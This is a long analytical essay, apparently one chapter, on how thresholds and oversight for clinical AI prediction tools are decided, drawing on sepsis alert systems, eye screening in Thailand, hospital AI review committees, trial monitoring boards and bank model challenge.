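The reasons a system gives may depend on the method that produces them. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman and colleagues (2026) showed two example alerts to seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The alerts came from a system that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient's condition will set off the hospital's early warning score. For each alert, two methods each listed the three factors that contributed most. In one example, one method put the vital sign that later triggered the alarm at the top of its list, while the other left it out.

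The disagreement didn't worry the clinicians much. They would treat the alert as a reason to examine the patient, and one doctor remarked that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. This is sensible when every explanation leads to the same first step. Fred could not have done the same, because he had to know why a burglary was predicted to choose between a patrol and advice about locks.

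However, Rahman and colleagues chose only correct alerts. On a ward, nobody knows in advance whether an alert is correct, and an explanation that doesn't fit the patient might be a sign that the alert is false. The interviews can't show whether clinicians would notice such a sign, or what they would do about it during a night shift.

One doctor also expected these tools to affect who wins arguments within a clinical team. The doctor said they become "bargaining chips" because people will always trust data in black and white more than someone's intuition. The Dutch intelligence officers may have benefited from this kind of trust, since managers believed an algorithm was behind their advice.

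### Domain experts in model development

A go-between would have less to explain if domain experts had helped to design the model. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 papers about building machine-learning systems to see what the experts did. The experts most often supplied data, usually by labelling examples (37 instances). They also explained or checked facts about their field (32), used or tried out the system (29), and gave advice about the problem (18). They helped decide what the system should do or how it should work in only four instances. Some papers count more than once, but only 18 involved experts in more than one phase of development.

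These figures may understate how much experts contribute, though the gap between 37 and four is large. Díaz and Smith searched for phrases such as "domain expert" in the titles of papers, so they would have missed a team that worked closely with doctors but didn't mention it in the title. Researchers also don't report every conversation, and companies may work differently from the academics who write most such papers.

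An expert who only supplies labels has little say in how people will use the model, including what predicted probability triggers an alert.

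## Hospital systems in use: who set the thresholds and what followed

Whoever chooses the score that triggers an alert also decides how many patients a system will miss and how many false alarms its users will get. Three hospital systems show how differently this choice can be made. Two predict sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can cause organ failure and is the leading cause of death in American hospitals. Early treatment can save lives, but the early symptoms are easy to mistake for something else. The third system checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes.

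### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, an American electronic health records company, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that hospitals commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients. Staff in those hospitals received alerts, but no one there knew how often the alerts were right.

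Wong and others published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model in 2021. At standard alerting thresholds, it detected 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients, and 12% of its alerts were correct. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites these figures as a reason for more testing. If 60 of every 1,000 patients developed sepsis, which is close to the recent rate at the University of Michigan's hospital, the model would flag about 165 patients, of whom 20 would have sepsis, and miss the other 40 cases.

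The model probably performed poorly in part because it used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it could flag patients whom a doctor was already treating for an infection. Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version uses a large set of decision trees and an international clinical definition of sepsis, and is trained on each hospital's own records. By August 2025, organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still had the original.

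Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had tuned it on their own past patients. The old version scored the same patients in the background. The new version's ability to rank patients measured 0.82 to 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The researchers chose a threshold for each health system at which the model detected 60% of sepsis cases. At this level of detection, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

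The table gives the new version's results. The number of flagged patients follows from the published figures.

| Health system | Score that detects 60% of cases | Patients flagged per 1,000 | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 190 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 150 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 85 | 25% | 10% |
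| MetroHealth | 35 | 55 | 20% | 20% |

Even after local tuning, a score of 30 meant different things in different places. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have detected fewer than 60% of its cases, and if Emory had used Michigan's threshold of 14, it would have had many more false alarms. Detecting 60% of cases was only the researchers' benchmark. Meeting it meant about seven false alarms per correct alarm in Michigan and three in Oregon, and a hospital might reasonably accept one of those rates but not the other.

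The last column of the table reflects Epic's advice that hospitals ignore scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis during that time. If these patients count as missed, the model detected only 42% of cases in Michigan. That count is harsh, because some of them were probably so ill on arrival that no doctor needed an alert. But under Epic's rule, the number of patients the model can help depends partly on how quickly a hospital draws and tests blood, which its clinicians know better than Epic does.

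The share of correct alerts also depends on what counts as an alert. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for several days can trigger many alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examined the new version at a threshold of 25. It found that 14.5% of alerts were correct when counted once per hospital stay, but only about 4% when counted once per score, or 24 false alerts for every true one. A manager who sees the first figure and a nurse who deals with the alerts could therefore reasonably disagree about how good the model is. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though most of the remaining ones would still be false.

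The study can't show how much of the improvement came from local tuning, because Epic changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis at the same time, and all four health systems had tuned the new version. This matters because a small hospital may not be able to do the work of tuning. A hospital could measure the effect of tuning by running the new version with and without it on the same patients.

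The new version may also look better than it is. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient who didn't need them, the alert can be recorded as a correct prediction. This effect was probably small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals switched versions. The results also fit the company's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86. That is an improvement, since *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models generally did worse in outside tests than the company reported. But accurate prediction doesn't guarantee better treatment, and Wong and colleagues did not study whether fewer patients died.

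### Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built its own system, Sepsis Watch, after staff cancelled 86% of the notifications from an earlier one, which had produced more than 100 pop-up warnings a day for some patients. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), who helped develop Sepsis Watch, describe it in *The Human Body is a Black Box*. A fixed rule checks every five minutes whether a patient in the emergency department already meets the criteria for sepsis. A deep learning model (a large neural network) estimates every hour how likely the other patients are to meet them soon.

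Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team, who work elsewhere in the building, see the results on a tablet. A black card means the patient meets the criteria, and a red card means the model's score is above 60%. In either case, a nurse calls the emergency doctor. The doctor, who never sees the tablet, decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis, and the nurse then checks that the treatment happens.

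Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that data scientists and clinicians chose the threshold together. The two groups wanted few false alarms and agreed on a maximum of four high-risk alerts an hour, which they thought one nurse could handle. During a three-month trial run in which the system's output did not affect patients, clinical leaders checked the threshold by reviewing 50 high-risk cases.

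This approach differs from calculating an action threshold from benefit and harm. It makes sense because an alert leads only to a telephone call, and a needless call mainly takes up the time of two busy people. But an average day had only about seven high-risk patients, far below the 96 alerts that the limit would allow. Even counting the 14 or so patients a day who already met the criteria, the nurse had about one patient an hour to call about. The team could probably have lowered the threshold and caught more cases, although alerts may come in bursts and the nurses had other work.

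At the chosen threshold, 20% of alerts were correct. If the score were a calibrated probability, more than 60% of patients with a red card would have developed sepsis. So, unless the two figures refer to different periods, the scores were at least three times too high. The team had picked the threshold by counting alerts and reviewing cases, which works even if the scores are inflated. Showing colours instead of numbers also helped, because a nurse who saw "65%" might have taken it literally. But a doctor told "high risk" by telephone may not realise that four out of five such patients won't develop sepsis.

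### The nurses' calls

For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. Both groups said they didn't know enough to judge whether the model was valid. Doctors sometimes asked why a patient's score was high, but the nurses couldn't tell them, because the system gives no reasons. The developers did know how it performed, and kept a large screen in their office showing its overall results.

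The nurses trusted the model more than the doctors did, possibly because the two groups saw different patients. One nurse noticed that many patients who came to her unit from the emergency department had been on Sepsis Watch. The doctors saw the false alarms, and one recalled two patients who had gone to intensive care without any call from a nurse. Neither group saw a representative sample. Several doctors asked for feedback on cases they had missed and the model had caught. That would have helped, but a fair report would also have included the cases the model missed.

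One doctor had noticed that whenever they ordered blood cultures, a call from Sepsis Watch seemed to follow an hour later. That is plausible, because the developers had deliberately included doctors' actions, such as giving antibiotics, among the model's inputs. These inputs made the predictions more accurate, but could also lead to calls about cases doctors already suspected. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, point out that advice that helps in an experiment may be superfluous on a ward if it arrives after the doctor has placed the order.

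Wong and colleagues tested for this in Epic's new version by comparing the time of each alert with the time of the doctor's first relevant order, and found that its accuracy fell only slightly. Its correct sepsis predictions typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians, depending on the health system.

The calls took skill. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins describe how Sepsis Watch disrupted relations among the hospital's staff and how the nurses did most of the work of repairing them. Nurses don't normally telephone senior doctors they have never met to suggest a diagnosis. *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (Hao, 2023) reports that one nurse's first reaction was, "Are you kidding me?" The nurses learned to read the patient's chart before calling, ask whether it was a good time, discuss several patients in one call, and avoid calling just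 before doctors changed shifts.

These habits made the calls more welcome but could also delay them. Some nurses waited for more test results before calling about a high-risk patient, because they didn't feel confident calling with so little information. The model was supposed to warn up to four hours ahead, so a nurse who waited two hours for a blood test could use up half that time. Still, the developers had good reasons for using nurses. Doctors told Sandhu and colleagues that they were more likely to ignore a pop-up than to ignore a person. Even those who doubted a warning said they watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner.

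Bailey and colleagues (2020) studied two English hospitals that used the same algorithm to detect sudden kidney damage. *Organising New Technologies* explains that one hospital sent the results straight to the wards, while the other sent them to go-betweens, specialist nurses who could recognise a mistaken diagnosis. These nurses had an advantage over the nurses at Duke because kidney damage was their own field. But even they would have had trouble noticing patients the algorithm had missed, because those patients wouldn't have been on the list.

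### Whether patients did better

In Duke's six months of baseline records, 51% of emergency patients with sepsis received all three recommended first steps (antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures) within three hours, and 8.9% died in hospital. The team planned to compare these figures with results after the launch. Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists 32,003 patients in a single group, with none randomly assigned to normal care.

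Claims of success are more common than comparisons that would support them. Hao writes that the system dramatically reduced deaths, but describes the evidence as anecdotal. A promotional brochure, *Duke Health Squeaky Clean Data Strategy That Prevents Sepsis*, gives a 31% reduction in sepsis deaths as a headline figure. The review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* presents some of Duke's baseline figures as improvements, although they describe patients treated before the launch.

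A large improvement would also be hard to credit to the deep learning model, because Duke introduced the fixed rule, the telephone calls and the monitoring of treatment at the same time. The rule accounted for about two thirds of the patients on the nurses' list. If 20% of the seven high-risk patients a day went on to develop sepsis, the model gave early warning of only one or two cases a day. Royer (2020), summarizing *Repairing Innovation*, notes that Elish and Watkins wondered whether care had improved because the nurses' calls kept sepsis in doctors' minds. One doctor told Sandhu and colleagues about imagining the Sepsis Watch nurses "looking down on me".

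The developers considered randomising patients but worried that doctors and nurses who had used the system for some patients would treat the others differently. They suggested that a later trial could randomise whole hospitals or departments. Half could use the complete system and half could use everything except the model's predictions, to measure what the model added.

The University of California, San Diego, has published results for its own sepsis model. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared patients in two emergency departments before and after the university introduced the model. The share who received the full recommended treatment rose by 5.0 percentage points, and the share who died of sepsis in hospital fell by 1.9 points. Nurses reported alerting a doctor in about 55% of cases, and those patients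 received antibiotics sooner.

This is better evidence than Duke's, and it fits with the benefit coming through the nurses. But nurses may have been quicker to call about patients who looked very ill, and doctors would have treated those patients quickly anyway. Sepsis care could also have been improving for other reasons, such as pressure on American hospitals to report how often they follow treatment guidelines.

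### Google's eye screening in Thailand

People with diabetes can go blind from damage to the retina. Google developed a system that looks for this damage in photographs, and clinics in Thailand tried it. Nurses used the results to tell patients whether they needed to see a specialist.

The developers had set a minimum quality for the photographs, and the system would not grade any below it. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* and found that this requirement clashed with working conditions there. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that 8% to 39% of images were rejected in Thai screening, and mentions poor lighting and slow connections among the difficulties.

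The share of patients affected by rejections can be higher than the share of images rejected. Suppose a nurse takes one photograph of each eye and a single rejection leads to a referral. A 39% rejection rate would affect 63% of patients if rejections in the two eyes were unrelated, and 39% if poor light always spoiled both photographs. For a rejection rate of 8%, the range is 8% to 15%.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study of the system, shows how the quality limit became part of clinic policy. Clinics referred 2,412 of 7,651 patients (31.5%) to a specialist, some for signs of disease or poor eyesight and others because their images could not be graded.

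Referring these patients protects them only if enough of them go. Suppose 100 patients have blurred photographs and five of them have dangerous eye disease. Suppose also that the system would still detect three of the five if it graded the photographs, and that 90% of patients told they have signs of disease see a specialist. On average, 2.7 of the five would then see one. Referring all 100 would do better only if more than 54% of them went. A developer can measure how often the system makes mistakes on blurred photographs, but the clinic's nurses are more likely to know how many patients will go.

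The prospective study ran from December 2018 to March 2020, and the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Retina specialists also checked every image as a safety measure. Such checks are valuable during a trial, and a specialist might be able to read a photograph the system had rejected. But they take up specialists' time that automated screening is supposed to save, and they make it hard to know how well the clinics would manage without the checks.

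### Which hospitals get studied

Many hospitals don't have the staff to test a model. Sendak and colleagues estimate that Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, roughly four years of full-time work for one person, not counting students and trainees. The hospitals in Wong and colleagues' study had researchers who could extract the scores, match them to outcomes and publish the results. A hospital that simply switches on a vendor's model may have nobody to do this, so the model's failures there are less likely to become known.

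Published results probably make hospitals' management of these systems look better than it is, since the hospitals that test a model can also correct its threshold. It is less clear whether the results exaggerate the models' accuracy. In Wong and colleagues' study, Epic's new version did worst at two large university hospitals, which treat many complicated cases, and it might do better at a small hospital with simpler ones. The people who publish may also have a stake in the system. Sendak and colleagues helped to build Sepsis Watch, and four of the 15 people Sandhu and colleagues interviewed had worked on its design.

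A fairer study would pick hospitals at random from all those using a model and send outside data scientists to test it. They could record the threshold in use, who had chosen it and why, and how many alerts were correct. They could also ask the clinicians to estimate how many alerts were correct before showing them the actual number.

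## Review boards that seat both kinds of expert

Duke's data scientists and clinicians agreed on the threshold for Sepsis Watch while working together on that one project. A hospital with dozens of models can't count on every project team doing the same, so some hospitals have a standing committee of domain experts and model experts that reviews AI systems before anyone uses them on patients.

### From proposal to retirement

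UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, began with a separate working group for each model. These groups had the right expertise for their own projects, but nobody had an overview of all the projects, according to *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022). UW Health then created a central committee with members from data science, informatics, clinical operations, ethics and other fields, and kept the working groups as its subcommittees.

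Anyone who wants to introduce a model first answers some basic questions on a form. If the central committee takes up the idea, it appoints a subcommittee with the expertise to complete the form, which must be done before the model can be approved. The committee's principles require a test on UW Health's own data and criteria for re-evaluating the model, especially its calibration, because patients' risks may change. Clinicians also have to check that the model predicts the right thing. The subcommittee keeps meeting after launch to monitor the model.

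By 2022, the committee had overseen ten deployments and two retirements, and had rejected one model because it performed too poorly to use. One of the retired models predicted busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. As patient numbers grew, the hospital put more doctors on every shift and no longer needed the prediction. The model still worked properly, so a data scientist who looked only at its accuracy would have had no reason to retire it.

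The committee doesn't necessarily review approved medical devices that the hospital can't modify, such as a program that looks for diabetic damage in photographs of the eye. This exemption saves time, but an accurate device can still cause problems in use, as the eye screening system in Thailand did when clinics had trouble with rejected photographs. Liao and colleagues also acknowledge that the committee may not know about AI built into a larger product. In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar problem in hospitals where each department buys its own AI.

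The University of California, Davis, gives its committee a narrower job. UC Davis Health's *Analytics Oversight Committee (AOC)* explains that the committee decides whether a tool is "safe enough". Nine other bodies, including procurement and the legal department, may examine other aspects of the tool. An applicant needs a clinical champion, an executive sponsor and a defined workflow. If the committee refuses a request, it lists its concerns in writing, and the applicant can fix the problems or take the request to a higher committee.

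### Duke's checkpoints

Duke staff must register every algorithm that may affect patient care, including rules that doctors wrote from experience, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. The oversight committee has two chairs, the medical school's vice dean for data science and a physician who is the chief health information officer. Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists 14 people, including five physicians, two nurses, a biostatistician, a lawyer and several regulatory specialists, but no patients. The subcommittee that evaluates models also has two chairs, the biostatistician and a physician who directs data science for women's health.

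A model passes through four phases, according to *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*. After development comes a silent evaluation, in which the model runs on current patients but does not influence their care. Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), a draft template for a fast-track review, shows what the committee may see before a launch:

- results from current patients, with a check of some patients' charts
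- an overall judgement of risks and benefits, including what false positives and false negatives could do
- a monitoring plan, with the measures to track, how often to check them, and when to update or retire the tool
- training materials, screenshots and a fact sheet for users.

Judging risks and benefits requires both kinds of expert. The template also has a place to record changes that could affect the tool's regulatory status, such as a new recommended threshold. In the earlier example, such a record could have prevented the data scientist from halving the scores while the doctor doubled her cut-off.

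For a later review, Duke Health's *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (2024) calls for a current report on the model's performance, its clinical effects and how much staff use it. The committee was overseeing 52 models in 2022, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*. An outsider can't judge from that figure how strict the committee is, because it doesn't include the number of models refused.

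### Stanford's assessments

Stanford Health Care has published more about its decisions. Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024), in *Standing on FURM ground*, describe an assessment of whether a model is fair, useful and reliable. It has three stages:

1. The assessors ask what problem the model would solve, estimate its benefits and costs, and look for ethical objections.
2. They work out how to test the model on local data, run it on the hospital's computers and fit it into people's work.
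3. They plan a silent trial, a live trial and long-term monitoring, including when to update or retire the model.

Clinicians, data scientists, financial analysts, ethicists and others each lead the parts they know about. A member of the data science team coordinates the work and compiles the report.

In the first stage, a computer simulation combines the model's accuracy with the staff's capacity to act on its flags. Suppose a model flags 20 patients a day, eight of whom would benefit from a phone call, and the nurse has time for ten calls. If she picks patients at random, she will reach about four of the eight. A data scientist who looked only at the model's accuracy would expect all eight to benefit.

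Stanford's assessors had completed the first stage for six proposals by 2024.

| Proposal | Patients a year | Expected to pay for itself | Moved towards use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find narrowed leg arteries | about 1,400 | yes | yes |
| Measure calcium in heart arteries on existing scans | about 5,800 | yes | no |
| Prevent emergency visits by cancer patients | about 700 | no | no |
| Find a severe type of heart attack in the emergency department | about 150 | no | no |
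| Improve records and billing codes | about 35,000 | yes | yes |
| Detect sepsis acquired in hospital | about 2,700 | no | no |

The reasons given for holding back proposals were mostly financial. The heart attack model would have affected too few patients for its cost, and the cancer proposal required full-time nurses. The sepsis model's performance also mattered, because the projected cost of the cases it missed was high compared with the benefit of those it found. Callahan and colleagues say that a proposal doesn't have to pay for itself, but all three that needed outside money were held back. Six cases are too few to show how the hospital weighs money against safety.

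A committee of hospital and medical school leaders reads the experts' reports once a month and recommends which proposals should advance. The experts who write the reports don't make the final decision. The leaders may see a summary that leaves out some of the experts' doubts, which March and Simon called uncertainty absorption. Stanford reduces the distance by having the assessors explain each part of the report to the people who proposed the model, who can argue back.

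For each model that goes ahead, the hospital names a clinical representative, a budget owner and someone responsible for the computing. None of the three is obviously accountable for inflated scores. The ethics interviewers do ask who takes responsibility for the model's performance, and in the calcium proposal they found a related gap, because it was unclear who would act on the results.

### How many hospitals test their models

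Hospitals without such committees may still test their models, and the American Hospital Association's surveys give some idea of how many do. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) analyse answers from 2,174 hospitals in 2024. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 66% had tested most or all of them for accuracy on their own patients' data. The figure was 53% for both bias testing and monitoring after launch. About a third did none of the three for most of their models, and 28% of that group were already using generative AI built into their patient records.

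These numbers probably overstate how well the hospitals test their models. One person answered for each hospital, and testing for "accuracy" could mean checking only how well a model ranks patients. A hospital could then answer yes even if the model's scores were twice the true risk.

The need for testing has grown quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. The share with generative AI built into patient records rose from 32% to 61% in a year. Hospitals that used AI used it for an average of 9.4 of the 16 kinds of task the survey covered. The study didn't measure testing, so it doesn't show whether testing kept up.

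Independent hospitals seem worst placed to seat both kinds of expert. Everson and colleagues cite 2023 data in which independent hospitals were less likely than hospitals in larger systems to test their models. In 2025, hospitals in larger systems were 43 percentage points more likely to build their own predictive models, which suggests they have more staff who could test one. Duke University's white paper on AI safety in health systems (2026) warns that limited access to staff with AI expertise could widen the gap between rich and poor hospitals.

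### What the frameworks recommend

*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) reviews published frameworks for introducing AI in healthcare (35 according to the abstract, 29 according to the results). The recurring advice to hospitals is to have a committee of data scientists, developers, clinicians, experts in ethics and law, and patients, and to involve its members from the choice of a model through to its monitoring. However, the frameworks give less coverage to how hospitals should organise this than to defining the problem or developing the model.

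Hussein and colleagues also found that much of the advice assumes the resources of a large university hospital. They therefore propose five levels of maturity:

| Level | Who oversees AI | Checks on models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Existing managers | Mostly the vendor's claims |
| 2 | A basic committee of clinicians and IT staff | Structured tests and regular reviews |
| 3 | A committee from several disciplines, supported by a data science team | Independent tests, with limits that trigger action |
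| 4 | A senior AI officer and specialised subcommittees | Studies on current patients and real-time monitoring |
| 5 | A centre that influences other hospitals | New methods and studies across several hospitals |

A hospital's weakest area determines its level, so a hospital with an excellent committee but no monitoring can't get past Level 2. By this rule, the 47% of hospitals that did not monitor most of their predictive models in 2024 would probably not reach Level 3.

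Hussein and colleagues call Level 2 the ideal minimum for hospitals that already use AI, but Level 2 does not require a data science team. IT staff can connect a model to patient records without knowing how to check its calibration, so a Level 2 committee could include clinicians and technical staff and still have no model expert. This may be a realistic compromise for a small hospital, though the hospital could get that expertise from a larger hospital or an outside statistician.

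Frameworks also leave open who has the final say. In *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence*, Cary, Russell and colleagues (2026) note that the National Academy of Medicine's 2025 code of conduct for AI doesn't assign decision rights to particular roles. Each hospital must decide who votes and whether, for example, a data scientist can block a model that every doctor wants.

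### A single accountable officer

A committee that meets once a month can't quickly switch off a faulty model. One proposal is to make a senior person answerable for all of a hospital's AI, sometimes with the title of chief health AI officer. UC San Diego Health gave that title to Karandeep Singh, a kidney specialist and data scientist who worked on the 2021 test of Epic's sepsis model.

The best argument for an officer is that each member of a large committee may assume someone else is watching the model. An officer could also overrule a department that is attached to its own tool. *Project Management and AI Portfolio Governance*, a guide for university hospitals, recommends that the governing body be able to shut down a failing tool without the agreement of the department that introduced it. Without this power, a committee that finds a problem may only be able to advise.

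But few people have Singh's combination of training. A doctor in the role will usually have to trust what data scientists report about the scores, and a data scientist will depend on doctors to explain the harms. The officer could also become a go-between, like the Dutch intelligence officers, and pass conclusions to executives without the doubts. Hussein and colleagues' Level 4 officer, who leads both AI strategy and AI governance, also has a conflict of interest, because someone whose success depends on introducing AI may be slow to stop it.

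The University of Pennsylvania put its AI steering committee under the joint authority of the head of radiology and the chief information officer (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024, *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting*). Ngwu (2026), in *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, recommends both a board with several kinds of expert and a named clinical owner for each tool, and argues that governance works only if someone has both the information and the authority to act.

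A sensible rule would let either the clinical owner or the lead data scientist suspend a model at once, but require the board's approval to restart it. A needless suspension usually does less harm than leaving a dangerous model running until the next meeting. This is less true if staff depend on the model, so they would need a plan for working without it.

### Committees that can recommend stopping a trial

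Clinical trials have had boards with both kinds of expert for decades. A data monitoring committee examines the interim results, which the doctors treating the patients usually don't see. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2006 guidance describes a typical committee as clinicians from the relevant specialties and at least one biostatistician. The committee recommends whether to continue the trial, and the sponsor normally makes the final decision.

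The members agree beforehand on what would make them recommend stopping, partly because repeated checks produce false alarms. If a treatment has no effect and the committee tests for one five times, each at the customary 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. A widely used rule by the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming keeps the overall chance at 5% by requiring much stronger evidence at the early checks. With five equally spaced checks, the first requires a p-value below about 0.000005 and the last requires one below about 0.04.

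Deciding what counts as harm takes clinical judgement as well as statistics. In the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of hormone treatment with 16,608 women, the committee recommended stopping in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5. Breast cancers had crossed the limit set in advance. An index that combined several serious outcomes, including heart disease, strokes and hip fractures, also suggested more harm than benefit. Clinical judgement had gone into choosing those outcomes before anyone knew the results.

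A hospital could write a similar rule for an alert. Suppose 20% of alerts are correct at launch, and clinicians decide that they would no longer want the alert if this fell to 10%. The data scientist works out how many alerts to check, and suggests checking 100 a month and suspending the model if ten or fewer are correct. If the share of correct alerts is still 20%, the chance of suspending the model needlessly is about 0.6% a month, or 7% over a year. If the share has fallen to 10%, the rule will suspend the model within three months about 93% of the time.

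This rule would not detect missed cases. To find those, someone would also have to check patients who triggered no alert. Trials also have a randomly assigned comparison group, which hospitals usually lack. This group lets a data monitoring committee see what happens without the treatment, whereas a hospital that gives every doctor the same model cannot see what happens without the model.

### Effective challenge in banks

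Banks use models to estimate losses and decide who gets a loan. In guidance issued in 2011, two American regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, called for "effective challenge" of these models. They defined it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get them corrected. The reviewers need the competence to find faults, incentives that don't reward approval, and enough influence to change the outcome. In Britain, the Bank of England calls for independent and effective challenge in its principles on model risk, which took effect in May 2024. It also expects banks to make a senior manager responsible for the whole system of controls.

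In early 2012, model reviewers at JPMorgan approved a new model that roughly halved the reported risk of a trading portfolio. The bank lost about $6 billion that year on trades in that portfolio by the so-called London Whale. One of the model's spreadsheets divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The bank's 2013 report found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of pressure from the unit that wanted the model, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook its flaws.

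Many hospital committees would find it hard to meet the standard of effective challenge. At a small hospital, the only data scientist may have helped build or choose the model. But a bank's reviewers may know less than a doctor about what a wrong decision does to the person affected, so independence doesn't replace domain knowledge.

### Capability decisions at AI companies

Companies developing the most advanced AI models have to judge whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. For biological weapons, this takes biologists who know which steps are difficult and model evaluators who know how to draw out what a model can do. A low test score may mean the model lacks the knowledge or the evaluators prompted it poorly, and a high score may come from questions about steps that any biology student could find online.

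In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models had, including filters against requests for help with biological weapons and better protection against theft of the model. The company had not established that the model crossed its threshold for giving dangerous help to people with basic technical training, but it could not rule this out, as it had for earlier models. In one of its tests, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet.

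OpenAI made a similar decision about cyberattacks in February 2026. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, had reached the "high" level of capability in cybersecurity, but it treated the model as if it had and applied the corresponding safeguards.

Both decisions fit Rudner's argument that the evidence required should depend on how bad a mistake would be. A company that demanded proof of danger before adding safeguards would be setting a very high threshold for acting against a very serious harm. But neither decision shows that the biologists and evaluators combined their knowledge well, because a company could choose the same safeguards out of general caution. Executives also made the final decision at both companies, which pay for the safeguards and profit from the release. By the banks' standard, the challenge would be more convincing coming from people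 with no stake in the launch.

### Evidence about who should be on the board

There is little direct evidence that a board with both kinds of expert makes better decisions, though it seems obvious that it should. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) notes that reports of how hospitals govern AI in practice remain rare. A review, *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, found 19 frameworks, but only six of the documents behind them came from primary studies.

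Neither Stanford's nor UW Health's account compares boards with different members. UW Health's ten deployments and one refusal could mean that it received good proposals or that its board was too lenient. Judging the board would require knowing what happened to patients after the approvals and whether the refused model would have helped.

Cary and colleagues looked at the case for including nurses, who often have to act on a model's output. They say nurse-led work on predicting sepsis and falls improved the models' calibration, but that few studies have measured the added benefit of involving nurses in design. Even good evidence of that benefit would be about building a model, not voting on one. Three of the paper's eight authors also sit on Duke's committee, so they know its work well but are not neutral about it.

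Researchers could test, without risk to patients, whether adding a data scientist from outside the project helps a board spot a faulty model. They could give boards the same file on an imaginary model with inflated scores, randomly choose which boards include the data scientist, and record the discussions. The file would contain enough local results to reveal the fault. Some boards with the extra member might still miss it, as groups in hidden profile experiments often do, and the recordings would show whether anyone had mentioned it.

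### Deference, one-off approval and delay

Seating both experts does not guarantee that both influence the decision. If only the data scientist can follow the test results, Hardwig's argument implies that the other members should defer to her. They might then approve a model because its ranking is excellent, without asking whether its probabilities are right. Including last year's outcomes with the test results would give clinicians something they can question. A second model expert from outside the project could check how the first produced the figures.

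Deference can also go the other way. At UC Davis, every proposal comes with a clinical champion and an executive sponsor, and a junior data scientist may hesitate to oppose them. Asking members to write down their concerns before the discussion would at least put the data scientist's doubts on record.

Another worry is that approval happens once, while patients and treatments keep changing. UC Davis Health may require a new review if the model gets new features or is used in a different workflow or for a different group of patients. But if the same hospital's patients change gradually while the model and workflow stay the same, people might not think to request a review. The subcommittees at UW Health and the later checkpoint at Duke protect better against this, if someone has time to collect the data.

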